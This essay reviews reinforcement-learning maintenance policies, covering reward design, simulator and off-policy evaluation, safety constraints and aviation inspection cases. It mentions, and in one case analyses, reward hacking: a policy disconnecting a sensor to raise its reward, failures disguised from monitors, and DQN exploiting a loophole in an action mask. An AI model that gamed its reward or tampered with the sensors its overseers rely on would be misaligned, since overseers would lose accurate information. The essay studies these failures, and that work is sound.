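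The loan experiment points to a risk that RLHS leaves open, although it doesn't test RLHS directly. A program can affect a simulated outcome through the actions of whoever follows its advice. For a known mechanism such as corrosion, the risk seems small and a simulation would be very useful. The risk is larger if the program can influence the people or systems whose behaviour the simulation includes.

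Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is enough for now, so they don't recommend MONA for current systems. They make an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

### Can experience correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton (2025) take nearly the opposite view of outcomes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data, and they hold that rewards grounded in outcomes can be corrected through experience. A plant following this approach would penalize its program for the breakdowns that actually happened, and would change the penalty if the program behaved badly.

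In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that people already know how to make them follow instructions or care about human welfare. He expects that the usual cycle of watching an agent, finding a fault and adjusting the training will eventually fail catastrophically. Cohen and colleagues also warn about agents that plan over long periods in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024).

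Both sides can cite the treatment example. A policy trained on long-term outcomes can learn that omitting the treatment causes a failure 515 days later, even if every overseer believed the treatment was useless. It can also learn that disconnecting a sensor increases its reward.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, people can correct a program after it goes wrong only if they notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break something else, can switch the program off and replace it, and do all this before serious damage occurs. A maintenance program is easy to switch off, and a higher penalty for omission is a simple fix, but noticing the problem in time is much harder.

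Suppose a company has one part due for treatment every day, and its program omits every treatment. The earliest failure comes on day 515. Even if engineers identify the cause at once and correct the reward that day, the program has already omitted 515 treatments. If late treatment still works, the crew can treat the other 514 parts for 12,850. The company then loses only one part, and it has corrected the reward from experience at a modest cost.

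If the damage is irreversible, all 515 parts fail, one a day for the next 17 months. The failures cost 515,000, and the omitted treatments saved 12,875. Correcting the reward protects parts that come due later, but not those already damaged. The number of failures already unavoidable equals the omissions per day times the delay in days, so an inspection that revealed the corrosion after 50 days would reduce that number from 515 to 50.

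Engineers are also unlikely to identify the cause from one failure. To distinguish a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 1%, they would need about 7,900 untreated parts and as many treated ones. At one part a day, the untreated parts alone would take more than 21 years, and a program that omits every treatment would provide no treated parts.

The company could limit the damage by letting the program omit treatments on only a few parts and waiting to see whether those parts fail. That works for failures that are common and come after a known delay. It doesn't work if one failure could destroy the plant, because only the owners of other plants could then use what was learned.

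## What experiments with learned maintenance policies show

Researchers have tested learned maintenance policies mostly in simulators, where a program can let thousands of parts fail without loss to anyone. These experiments show whether a program finds a good policy for the reward it receives, and sometimes they also show that the reward was wrong. The bearing study by Lee and colleagues shows both, because its published figures are detailed enough for readers to work out what the programs were doing.

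### Six bearings and one crew

The simulator uses records of six real bearings that ran until they failed, after 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps. Each run lasts 8,000 steps, and one crew can service at most one bearing per step. A working bearing costs 1 per step, a service costs 25, and a failure carries a penalty of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000. In the main version, which Lee and colleagues call oracle dynamics, a service restarts the bearing's own record from the beginning. In the other version, estimated dynamics, a serviced bearing gets a new lifetime drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the original six.

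The planner makes a new 20-step plan at every step. It rules out failures, so the penalty doesn't affect it. The learning programs, DQN and PPO, each used a discount factor of 0.99 and three random seeds. DQN trained for 1,500 runs and PPO for 1,000.

The planner had no failures and cost 49,176 at every penalty. The table gives the averages for the learning programs under oracle dynamics. The last column is calculated from the published lifetimes.

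| Failure penalty | DQN cost | DQN failures | PPO cost | PPO failures | Cost of never servicing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 | 8,134 |
| 500 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 | 10,534 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 | 13,534 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 | 37,534 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 | 67,534 |

At a penalty of 10,000, the planner cost less and was more reliable than either learning program. At lower penalties, the learning programs cost less than the planner but let bearings fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that planning suits plants with strict reliability requirements, and learning suits plants where limited failures are acceptable. But few operators would consider DQN's failures limited, since it lost all six bearings at four of the five penalties.

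Random lifetimes made little difference to the planner, which still had no failures and cost 48,936. They mattered more for PPO, whose failures at a penalty of 10,000 rose from 1.2 to 3.8 per run.

### What the cost formula rewards

The reanalysis that follows is arithmetic from the published figures, not a finding of Lee and colleagues. It uses oracle dynamics throughout.

The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps, so never servicing anything costs 7,534 plus six penalties. DQN's cost at the four lower penalties is exactly this amount. Never servicing is also cheaper than the planner as long as

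$$7{,}534 + 6F < 49{,}176, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F < 6{,}940$$

where $F$ is the penalty. The reason is again that a dead bearing costs nothing to run. Keeping six bearings running for 8,000 steps costs 48,000 before any servicing. A service adds a net 24, because the bearing has no running cost on that step, so the planner's total implies 49 services. Servicing therefore accounts for only about 2% of the planner's cost, and nearly all the rest is the cost of having bearings that work.

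Keeping the longest-lived bearing running takes two services and costs 8,048, whereas letting it fail costs 2,803 plus the penalty, so letting it fail is cheaper if the penalty is below 5,245. For the shortest-lived bearing the threshold is 7,845, and the other four thresholds lie in between. The cheapest possible policy is therefore to let every bearing fail when the penalty is any of the four lower values, and to keep every bearing running when it is 10,000.

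DQN found the policy with the lowest stated cost at four of the five penalties. PPO did worse by that measure, although it looks more careful because it prevented some failures. With a penalty of 1,000, its policy cost 25,330 when 13,534 was possible.

Charging even 1 per step for the production lost while a bearing is out of action would change the result. Never servicing would then cost 48,000 plus six penalties, and the planner's policy would cost less at any penalty above 196.

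Lee and colleagues suggest trying average-reward learning, which maximises the long-run average reward per step without discounting. With their formula, this could make matters worse. Over an endless run, a dead fleet averages zero reward per step and a working fleet averages about −6.15, so never servicing the fleet would score best whatever the penalty.

### Does discounting explain the failures?

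Lee and colleagues inspected DQN's policies and found that they hardly ever serviced a bearing. They tentatively attribute this to discounting, because a factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, much shorter than any bearing's life. They also list other possible causes, including how DQN explored.

But servicing can wait until a failure is near. One step before a failure, servicing is better if the penalty exceeds the cost of a service plus the discounted cost of running the restored bearing. That running cost can't exceed $1/(1-0.99)$, or 100, so servicing is better once the penalty is above about 125. The timing doesn't have to be exact either. With a penalty of 1,000, servicing at any point in roughly the last 350 steps is better than letting the bearing fail.

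Servicing therefore gives the higher discounted return at every penalty except 100. Discounting alone can't explain why DQN, which was trained to maximise that return, let all six bearings fail at three of the other four penalties and nearly all of them at the fourth.

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues raised the discount factor to 0.999, which made little difference. But the change also gives more weight to the running costs that a failed bearing saves, which can now total nearly 1,000. Servicing is then the better policy only if the penalty is above about 1,050. At a penalty of 500, raising the discount factor makes letting the bearings fail the better policy, so at the lower penalties the test is weak evidence for or against their explanation.

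At 10,000, the undiscounted cost and the discounted cost, with either discount factor, both favour preventing every bearing failure. DQN still averaged between 5.3 and 6 failures across the four versions Lee and colleagues tried. The problem was in the learning, because the objective favoured the right policy but DQN didn't find it.

Exploration may be part of the reason. DQN started by acting at random and gradually reduced its share of random actions to 5%. With seven actions to choose from, random actions at that rate still service each bearing about once every 140 steps. A program that never chose to service anything would therefore have about one failure per training run, compared with six when it was tested without random actions. The two longest-lived bearings would almost never fail during training, so the program would have little chance to learn that they needed servicing.

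### Shaping, masking and the choice of program

Lee and colleagues also tried two simple ways to make the learning programs more reliable. Reward shaping multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training. Action masking removed the option of doing nothing whenever a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. The table shows the average number of failures per run under oracle dynamics.

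| Failure penalty | DQN | DQN, shaped | DQN, masked | PPO | PPO, shaped | PPO, masked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Shaping seems to have had little effect, but the way Lee and colleagues selected the final programs may have hidden its effect. They saved a copy of each program every 200 training runs, tested the copies and kept the one with the lowest undiscounted cost under the original penalty. For penalties up to 5,000, a copy that let every bearing fail therefore ranked above any copy that serviced them.

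The published results can be used to check this. Shaping turns a penalty of 1,000 into 10,000 during training, so PPO with shaping at 1,000 trained on the same reward as PPO without shaping at 10,000. Both used the same three random seeds, so the saved copies should have been identical, and only the test for choosing among them differed. The copies chosen at a penalty of 10,000 averaged 1.2 failures, and those chosen at 1,000 averaged 3.9. The pattern was the same for shaped training at 500, which averaged 4.1 failures, and ordinary training at 5,000, which averaged 2.6. It seems that a larger penalty did teach PPO to be more careful, and that the selection rule then discarded the more careful copies.

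Another pair of results supports the assumption that the copies were identical. Shaped training at 100 and ordinary training at 1,000 gave the same average number of failures, 5.1. Their costs differ by 4,620, the gap the penalties would produce if the same copies had been chosen both times. The selection rule doesn't explain DQN's results at 10,000, where the test favoured copies that serviced the bearings.

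Masking helped PPO more than DQN, which still lost about five bearings when masked. In one setting, masking prevented every PPO failure. But masked PPO always cost more than the planner, between 54,924 and 73,921 per run.

The reason appears to be a loophole in the mask. When a bearing was badly worn, the mask required the crew to service a bearing, but not necessarily the worn one. At penalties of 100 and 500, DQN's total cost exactly matches that of a policy that services the longest-lived bearing 853 times and lets the other five fail. Under that policy, the mask would forbid idling on exactly 853 steps. DQN therefore probably serviced a healthy bearing repeatedly while the worn ones ran to failure. Even this policy had a lower cost than keeping all six bearings working, under the undiscounted measure used for selection.

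### How far the comparison can be trusted

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only three seeds per setting and ran no significance tests, and all the data came from six bearings. Their programs could read the remaining life directly, whereas a real plant would have to estimate it. They also deliberately gave the methods different objectives, so the planner's perfect record follows from its instructions and doesn't show that planning is better than learning in general. A fairer test would give the planner a finite penalty or the learning programs an explicit limit on failures.

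There is also a problem with their simple baseline, a fixed rule that services a bearing once less than a quarter of its life remains. Lee and colleagues report that it had no failures but cost 231,336, nearly five times as much as the planner. That cost implies about 7,639 services in 8,000 steps. The rule as described would need only about 65 services and cost about 49,560, less than 1% more than the planner. The reported cost is also identical under oracle and estimated dynamics, which would be strange if the crew were responding to wear. Most likely, the program didn't implement the rule as described.

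If so, the bearing problem can be solved without planning or learning. A plant that knows the remaining life of every bearing can follow a one-line rule and do almost as well as the planner, and better than both learning programs when the penalty is 10,000.

The planner's computing time is not a serious drawback here either. Lee and colleagues report that the planner took about 90 minutes per run, while a trained program took about 10 seconds per run. The planner therefore needed about 0.7 seconds per decision, and each step represents ten seconds of real time. A larger fleet could be a problem, since the number of possible combinations of wear grows quickly with the number of bearings.

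### Planning inspections when damage is hidden

In the best-known study of learned inspection schedules, the policy cannot observe how much life a component has left. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) simulates a system of ten deteriorating components over 50 years. Each component can be intact or have minor, major or severe damage, and it can fail from any of these conditions. An inspection identifies the condition correctly between 70% and 84% of the time. Each year the policy decides whether to inspect, partly repair or replace each component.

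The program bases its decisions on a probability for each possible condition of a component. It updates these probabilities every year, using a model of how components deteriorate and any new inspection results. This deals with one difficulty of hidden damage, because the estimated risk can rise even while nobody inspects the component. It only works if the model includes that damage. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou assume that the deterioration rates are already known, so their program doesn't have to discover that neglect causes failures.

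One experiment compared a learned maintenance policy with seven conventional strategies, such as replacing components only after they fail, or inspecting whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a threshold. All but the simplest had settings, which were tuned before the comparison. The best of the seven still cost about 42% more than the learned policy. The learned policy spent more on inspections than the three best conventional strategies did, and used the results to choose repairs that reduced risk.

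The task avoids two problems of the bearing study. First, the program can't save money by leaving a failed system broken, because a failure costs 50 times the price of rebuilding the system, plus 2.5 times that price for every year it stays out of service. Second, the delays span far fewer decisions. With the task's discount factor of 0.975, a failure 50 years away still counts for 28% of its full cost, compared with 0.6% for the bearing failure 515 steps away. Deciding once a year makes learning much easier, but it would be far too slow for bearings that fail within hours.

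Andriotis and Papakonstantinou also added limits on spending and risk. For spending, they made the money already spent part of the state and blocked any action that would exceed a five-year budget. When budgets were tight, the program cut inspections first, which left money for major repairs. Reducing the budget from 20% to 15% of the cost of rebuilding the system greatly increased the risk but saved little on maintenance over 50 years. In one simulation, a component failed in year 38 and the program had to wait until year 40 for the money to replace it.

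Andriotis and Papakonstantinou limited risk with a penalty that changed during training, so the program met the limit only on average. The limit applied to the expected discounted cost of damage. The same method can limit the probability of failure directly, and they give the formula, but they didn't use it in their experiments. At the limit of 2.75 times the rebuilding cost, the system could have at most a 5.5% chance of failing if all failures came at the start, but nearly 20% if they came at the end, because discounting makes later failures count for less. When they lowered the limit below twice the rebuilding cost, the program had to replace components so often that they considered its policies unrealistic.

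### Correcting the program's decisions

A plant can also have a learning program propose a maintenance schedule and a separate program correct it. Rokhforoz and Fink (2021), in *Safe multi-agent deep reinforcement learning for joint bidding and maintenance scheduling*, tested this on six simulated generating units that compete to sell electricity. Each unit learns what price to offer and when to shut down for maintenance. A safety filter then finds the schedule closest to the proposed one that gives each unit at least one day of maintenance in every 100 and never shuts down more than two units at once.

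With the filter, the units followed both rules throughout training. Without it, they once went about 200 days with no maintenance, and in another period most of them shut down together.

The skipped maintenance isn't surprising, because each unit's reward was its income from electricity minus its generating and maintenance costs. The reward didn't include failures, so maintenance just lowered it, and only the filter made the units do any.

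This filter avoids the loophole in the bearing study's mask because it requires maintenance on every unit separately. However, it guarantees only an amount of maintenance, which keeps the risk of failure low only if the engineers chose that amount well. Rokhforoz and Fink didn't simulate failures, so their results can't show whether one day in 100 is enough. They report higher profits than with an older learning method, but both methods used the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter reduced profits.

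### Production lines and roads

On a production line, a broken machine stops output, so a program has an immediate incentive to prevent breakdowns. In *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems*, Lamprecht, Wurst and Huber (2021) simulated two five-machine lines, each with one repair crew. The machines differed in speed and wear on the first line and were closely matched on the second. Preventive maintenance took 5 time steps and repairing a breakdown took 20.

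One program was trained on output alone and another on a reward that included the costs of maintenance, breakdowns and lost production. Both were compared with a simple rule that serviced machines in the order they passed a tuned wear threshold. The table shows averages over 100 simulated runs.

| Policy | Parts made, first line | Breakdowns repaired, first line | Parts made, second line | Breakdowns repaired, second line |
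|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on output alone | 63.8 | 2.4 | 56.0 | 6.4 |
| Trained on costs | 65.4 | 2.2 | 98.1 | 1.0 |
| Tuned simple rule | 63.1 | 3.0 | 85.5 | 5.5 |

The program trained on costs beat the simple rule on both lines, by about 4% and 15%, and had the lowest maintenance costs. This is better evidence for learning than the bearing study, because the rule had been tuned and the learned policy did better on output, costs and breakdowns.

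The program trained on output alone sent the crew to service something whenever they were free, and on the second line it made far fewer parts than the simple rule. Lamprecht and colleagues attribute this to a reward that ignores costs. That explains the high maintenance bill but not the low output. A program that succeeded in maximising output would have made at least as many parts as the others, so this too was partly a failure of learning.

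The discount factor may have contributed. An automatic search for good settings gave 0.87 for the output reward and 0.993 for the cost reward, so a breakdown 20 decisions away counted for about 6% of its full weight under the output reward and 87% under the cost reward. Lamprecht and colleagues also used the settings from the first line unchanged on the second. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the settings.

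Road maintenance has much longer delays, and a program can't learn by resurfacing a real road thousands of times. Latifi, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on public records of American roads to predict roughness and rut depth (*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Predictive Maintenance Planning of Road Assets*, 2021). They used these networks as a simulator in which a program learned when and how to repair a road. In a case study in Texas, the program produced a 20-year plan that kept the road in good or fair condition.

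A simulator built from real records is more realistic than one built from assumed rates of wear. But the plan's good results are themselves predictions by the networks. If the networks overestimate the benefit of a rare treatment, the program will tend to choose it, just as a policy exploits errors in a learned reward, and the simulated road will still appear to be in good condition. Only observations of real roads could reveal the error, and some of the evidence would take 20 years to collect.

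### The newest studies and the lack of field trials

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these weaknesses with nine simulated industrial tasks, including one on compressor maintenance. Each task records broken limits separately from the reward, so researchers can train programs under explicit limits, which Lee and colleagues left for later work. When Ramanujam and colleagues tested several existing methods, the methods could handle some tasks, but other tasks exposed what the researchers call fundamental limitations. A program may therefore fail to learn to meet a limit even when the limit is stated correctly.

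Yasuno (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment*, trained programs to schedule maintenance for a group of pumps. The method estimates the range of possible returns, not only the average, so a designer can give more weight to bad outcomes. The reward at each step also depends on the condition of every pump, so the program is continually rewarded for keeping pumps in normal condition. Yasuno compared safety-first, balanced and cheaper strategies, and found that the safety-first strategy had the best return on investment, 3.91, although it required 31% more spending.

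Yasuno describes the system as ready for immediate industrial use and reports 95.66% operational stability. These results come from 3,000 training episodes, not from use in a plant. The stability figure also doesn't measure the probability of serious failure, so a plant with a limit of one serious failure in a hundred couldn't use it to tell whether the policy met that limit.

A brief search of research preprints found no field deployment of a learned maintenance policy with measured costs or failures. The search didn't cover trade publications or company reports, so such deployments may exist. Yasuno mentions recent industrial implementations, but the evidence described for one of them is performance on industrial-scale datasets, not results from a plant after it adopted a policy.

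*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language model training, and finds that field applications there are also rare and few are well documented. Its cases include inventory management, pricing and building control, but not maintenance. The survey discusses engine replacement as a decision problem but doesn't count it as a field application, because in a real deployment the policy has to affect which conditions the equipment reaches.

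Some related work also lacks comparisons with human decisions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) describes a program that balanced setup times and due dates better than standard scheduling rules in a simulated coating plant with random disturbances and machine breakdowns, but it leaves a comparison with human schedulers in real plants for future work. A maintenance crew may know about a strange noise or a bad batch of parts that no simulator includes, so beating a fixed rule in simulation doesn't show that a program would beat the crew.

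## How to test whether a learned policy is safe to follow

Plant managers have to decide whether to adopt a learned maintenance policy before its worst effects have had time to appear. They can study machines that have already run under the policy, records from earlier crews, and simulations. They can also limit what the policy may do and have engineers review its recommendations. All of these methods depend on assumptions about how damage develops, and a wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble for years.

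### A clean operating record

Suppose the plant's limit is one serious failure per 10,000 machine-years, and nothing has failed since it adopted the policy. If each machine has a chance $p$ of failing in a year, and machines fail independently, the chance of no failures in $n$ machine-years is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

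If a policy runs for n machine-years without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 failure-free machine-years, a plant therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 3% a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free machine-years, or 150 years for a company with 200 machines. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 machine-years.

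Delayed damage further weakens the evidence from a trial with no failures. If a step lasts a day, an untreated part in the hidden-damage example can't fail for 515 days. In a two-year trial of 1,000 machines, failures could therefore appear only in the last 215 days, which amount to about 590 machine-years. The upper bound on the failure rate in that period is about 0.5% a year, compared with 0.15% if all 2,000 machine-years are counted.

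The calculation also assumes that machines fail for unrelated reasons. If a thousand machines are greased from one bad batch, their results are closer to a single test than to a thousand. If the designer retrains the program, the plant has a new policy, and the old record is evidence about it only to the extent that the two policies make the same decisions.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft's pitch depended on a jackscrew, a threaded rod that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal surface at the tail. The threads of the nut had worn away, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

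The NTSB attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. It said the airline's decision to lengthen the lubrication interval contributed, as did the approval of that decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It said a longer FAA-approved interval between end play checks, which measure thread wear, also contributed.

Three weeks after the crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that Alaska Airlines explained its longer lubrication interval by citing "demonstrated reliability". But an airline that had flown 30 aircraft for four years without a jackscrew failure would have only 120 aircraft-years of evidence, which would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.5% per aircraft per year.

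According to the NTSB, the longer interval made a missed or inadequate lubrication more likely to lead to excessive wear. To use invented numbers, suppose the threads can run for 2,500 hours on one proper greasing, and mechanics botch one lubrication in 20. With lubrication every 600 hours, the threads run too long only if mechanics botch four in a row, a 1 in 160,000 chance. With lubrication every 2,000 hours, one botched job is enough, a 1 in 20 chance. Both schedules produce the same clean record as long as the mechanics do the work properly.

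Even the short interval is less safe than this calculation suggests if one fault can make every lubrication ineffective. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. A shorter interval would at least have given mechanics more chances to find the blockage.

The crash didn't settle the question at once either. In February 2000, The Seattle Times reported that the accident was still far from being linked to lubrication and mentioned a manufacturing defect as a possible cause. The NTSB adopted its report on 30 December 2002, so an operator that waited for an official finding before shortening its interval would have waited almost three years.

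Regulators can sometimes act on calculation instead. If hidden faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and an inspection every $T$ hours finds all of them, the equipment is faulty for a fraction $\lambda T/2$ of the time, approximately. In November 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered more frequent inspections of de-icing valves on ATR turboprops (UA.News, *European aviation regulator introduces ATR aircraft checks every 160 hours*, 2026). EASA warned that a faulty valve may go unnoticed until the aircraft encounters ice. For some modified aircraft, the longest permitted interval fell from 1,050 flight hours to 160, which reduces the average time a fault stays hidden from 525 hours to 80.

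The order followed a 2024 crash in Brazil and an analysis of how the valves could fail. Investigators listed several de-icing malfunctions among the factors in the crash. Engineers could use the formula to estimate the benefit of a shorter interval without waiting for more accidents, but it requires a good estimate of $\lambda$ and an inspection that actually finds the fault.

### Judging a new policy from old records

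A plant may have thousands of records from earlier crews and none from the new policy. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's performance from the old records. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) explains that this method is meant for situations where the environment is largely unknown and trying the policy out could be costly or dangerous.

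The standard method is importance weighting. If the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce a given record, that record counts for more. With $G_i$ as the outcome of record $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This works well for a single decision. Say a crew treated 90% of parts, chosen at random, and the new policy never treats any. In 10,000 records, about 1,000 parts are untreated and get a weight of 10 each, while the treated parts get a weight of 0. If 100 untreated parts failed, the new policy's estimated failure rate is 100 × 10 / 10,000, or 10%. The plant gets this estimate without leaving any more parts untreated.

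Weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the method becomes unreliable on long records. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action, and the old crew took that action 90% of the time at each step. The proportion of 100-step records that match throughout is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. A million records would include about 27 matches, each with a weight of about 38,000. If none of those 27 ended in failure, the new policy's failure rate could still be as high as 11%.

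Some methods add a margin for error. Berducci and Grosu build on work that uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. With the simplest of these, Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at 95% confidence is

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where $b$ is the largest possible weighted outcome. If a failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, $b$ is about 38,000 here, and reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 20 trillion records. Sharper inequalities bring the number down to tens of millions, which is still far more than a plant will have.

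Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records gives steadier estimates, but a few records still determine the result. Many more records would match if an engineer could ignore every step except the treatment decisions, but the engineer would need to know from another source that only those decisions affected failure.

The weights also assume that the records include everything that influenced the old crew's decisions. Suppose one part in ten rattles, and the crew treats only those. Rattling parts fail 8% of the time after treatment and would fail 20% of the time without it. Quiet parts fail 1% of the time. If nobody writes down the rattle, the records show an 8% failure rate for treated parts and 1% for untreated parts. Importance weighting then gives an estimated failure rate of 1% for a policy of never treating. The true rate is 2.9%, compared with 1.7% under the crew, so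 a test with a 2% limit would pass a policy that exceeds it.

Another approach is to fit a model of the machine to the records and run the new policy in the model. Whole records no longer have to match, because the model can combine an early stretch of one with a later stretch of another, but this can introduce bias. If the crew treated 90% of parts and every untreated part failed at step 515, a model based only on age and sensor readings would predict that 10% fail at step 515 under any policy, because treated and untreated parts have the same readings. The true rate is 0% if the crew always treats and 100% if it never does. More records would not correct the error, only narrow the statistical uncertainty around 10%.

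Doubly robust methods start from the model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. But the correction is very noisy when few records match the learned policy. Neither the model nor the weights can make up for relevant information that was never recorded.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to evaluate such a policy from records is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

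The researchers learned the policy from the records of about 17,000 patients and tested it on about 79,000 from a second database. Their off-policy estimates gave its treatment choices a higher value than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones.

The comparison of doses is weak evidence. Doctors may depart from a typical dose because a patient is unusually ill in a way the database doesn't capture, just as the crew in the earlier example treats the parts that rattle. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) raised this problem of missing variables and warned that a large database can contain very little evidence about a policy that differs from what doctors did. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, about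 one patient in 260,000 would match throughout, and the whole test database would be expected to contain less than one such patient.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four kinds of hazardous treatment decision. On patient records, the AI Clinician recommended fewer decisions of three of these kinds than the doctors had made, with no significant difference for the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage these decisions and trained a safer version, with no apparent loss of performance.

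This kind of check doesn't need records that match over many steps, because experts can judge each recommendation separately. A plant could check its policy for skipped lubrications or overlapping shutdowns in the same way. But the check covers only hazards the experts already know. The evidence in these studies also comes from old records, not from a comparison of patients treated with and without the program's advice.

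### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can run through 30,000 machine-years of operation in an afternoon, but an optimiser can exploit the simulator's errors just as it exploits errors in a learned reward.

Consider a plant that has always serviced a machine at least every 700 hours. Each service costs 25 and each failure 1,000. From the plant's records, engineers conclude that the chance of a failure between services is 0.001% for every hour in the interval, so doubling the interval doubles the chance. In reality, wear accelerates, and the chance is

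$$0.00001\,T + 4 \times 10^{-15}\,T^4$$

for an interval of $T$ hours. The second term adds only a tenth of a percentage point at 700 hours, and the plant would need tens of thousands of service intervals to notice it. This table gives the approximate cost per 1,000 hours of operation:

| Service interval | Cost in the simulator | True cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 700 hours | 46 | 47 |
| 1,000 hours | 35 | 39 |
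| 1,200 hours | 31 | 38 |
| 2,500 hours | 20 | 83 |

The simulator is accurate for every interval the plant has used. But in the simulator, servicing does not reduce the number of failures per hour, so a longer interval always saves money. A program that can choose any interval up to 2,500 hours will therefore choose 2,500. The engineers expect costs to fall by more than half, but costs rise by about three quarters, and the chance of a failure between services goes from 0.8% to 18%.

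Changing the shape of the simulator's wear curve would reveal the problem, but running the policy a million more times with the same curve would not. If two curves fit the records about equally well and one predicts a cost of 20 while the other predicts 83, the records don't support the policy. A simpler test checks whether the policy's choices fall within the range of the data, and an interval of 2,500 hours would fail it.

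Engineers can also introduce faults, such as a botched lubrication, a blocked grease passage or a sensor that keeps reporting the last good value. They should not retrain the program for these tests, because it may then learn to cope only with the faults it has practised on. Testing the policy in a second simulator, built by different people from different records, is a good way to catch accidental errors, but it will not reveal a mistake that both groups make, such as wrongly believing that a coating is decorative.

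### Limits on what the program can do

A designer can try to build safety into training. Berducci and Grosu score each step 1 if it breaks a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and they require the expected discounted total to stay below a threshold. They interpret this total as a failure probability discounted over time.

Discounting matters when damage is slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure after 515 steps adds only about 0.0057 to the total, so a policy under which every part fails at that point would satisfy a threshold of 0.01. The distortion is much smaller in Berducci and Grosu's main example, a cart that has to balance a pole and pass under an obstacle, because failures come quickly. For maintenance, the designer should leave the safety cost undiscounted, even when discounting other costs.

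At best, constrained training guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit in the training environment. If that environment is a simulator, the guarantee is only as good as the simulator's model of wear. The guarantee also holds only if the learning algorithm finds a policy that meets the limit, which existing methods often fail to do.

Safe policy improvement starts from a policy that people already trust. Berducci and Grosu describe safety as a property of the learning algorithm, which must have a low probability of returning a policy that performs below a given level. For a plant, that level could be the current crew's performance. The algorithm uses some of the crew's records to propose a change and the rest to cautiously estimate how the changed policy would perform. If the estimate is below the required level, the plant keeps the old policy.

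This guarantee doesn't require a simulator, but it holds only if the records include the probabilities with which the crew chose its actions, or good estimates of them, and cover a long enough period to include the failures. The machines must also keep behaving as they did when the crew made the records.

Small changes are much easier to test than large ones. If the new policy agrees with the old crew 99.9% of the time, about 60% of 515-step records match the new policy throughout, compared with almost none at 90%. A plant could therefore move towards a better policy gradually. But if a step lasts a day, each round of changes takes 515 days to show its effects, so ten rounds take 14 years. And if each round has a 5% chance of approving a harmful change, the chance of approving at least one of 20 harmful changes is 64%.

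Masks and shields work while the program is running. A mask removes forbidden actions before the program chooses, and a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. Neither depends on how well the program has learned, so even an untrained program will follow the rule. Rokhforoz and Fink therefore argue that their generating units could learn in the real electricity market instead of a simulated one, with a safety filter in place.

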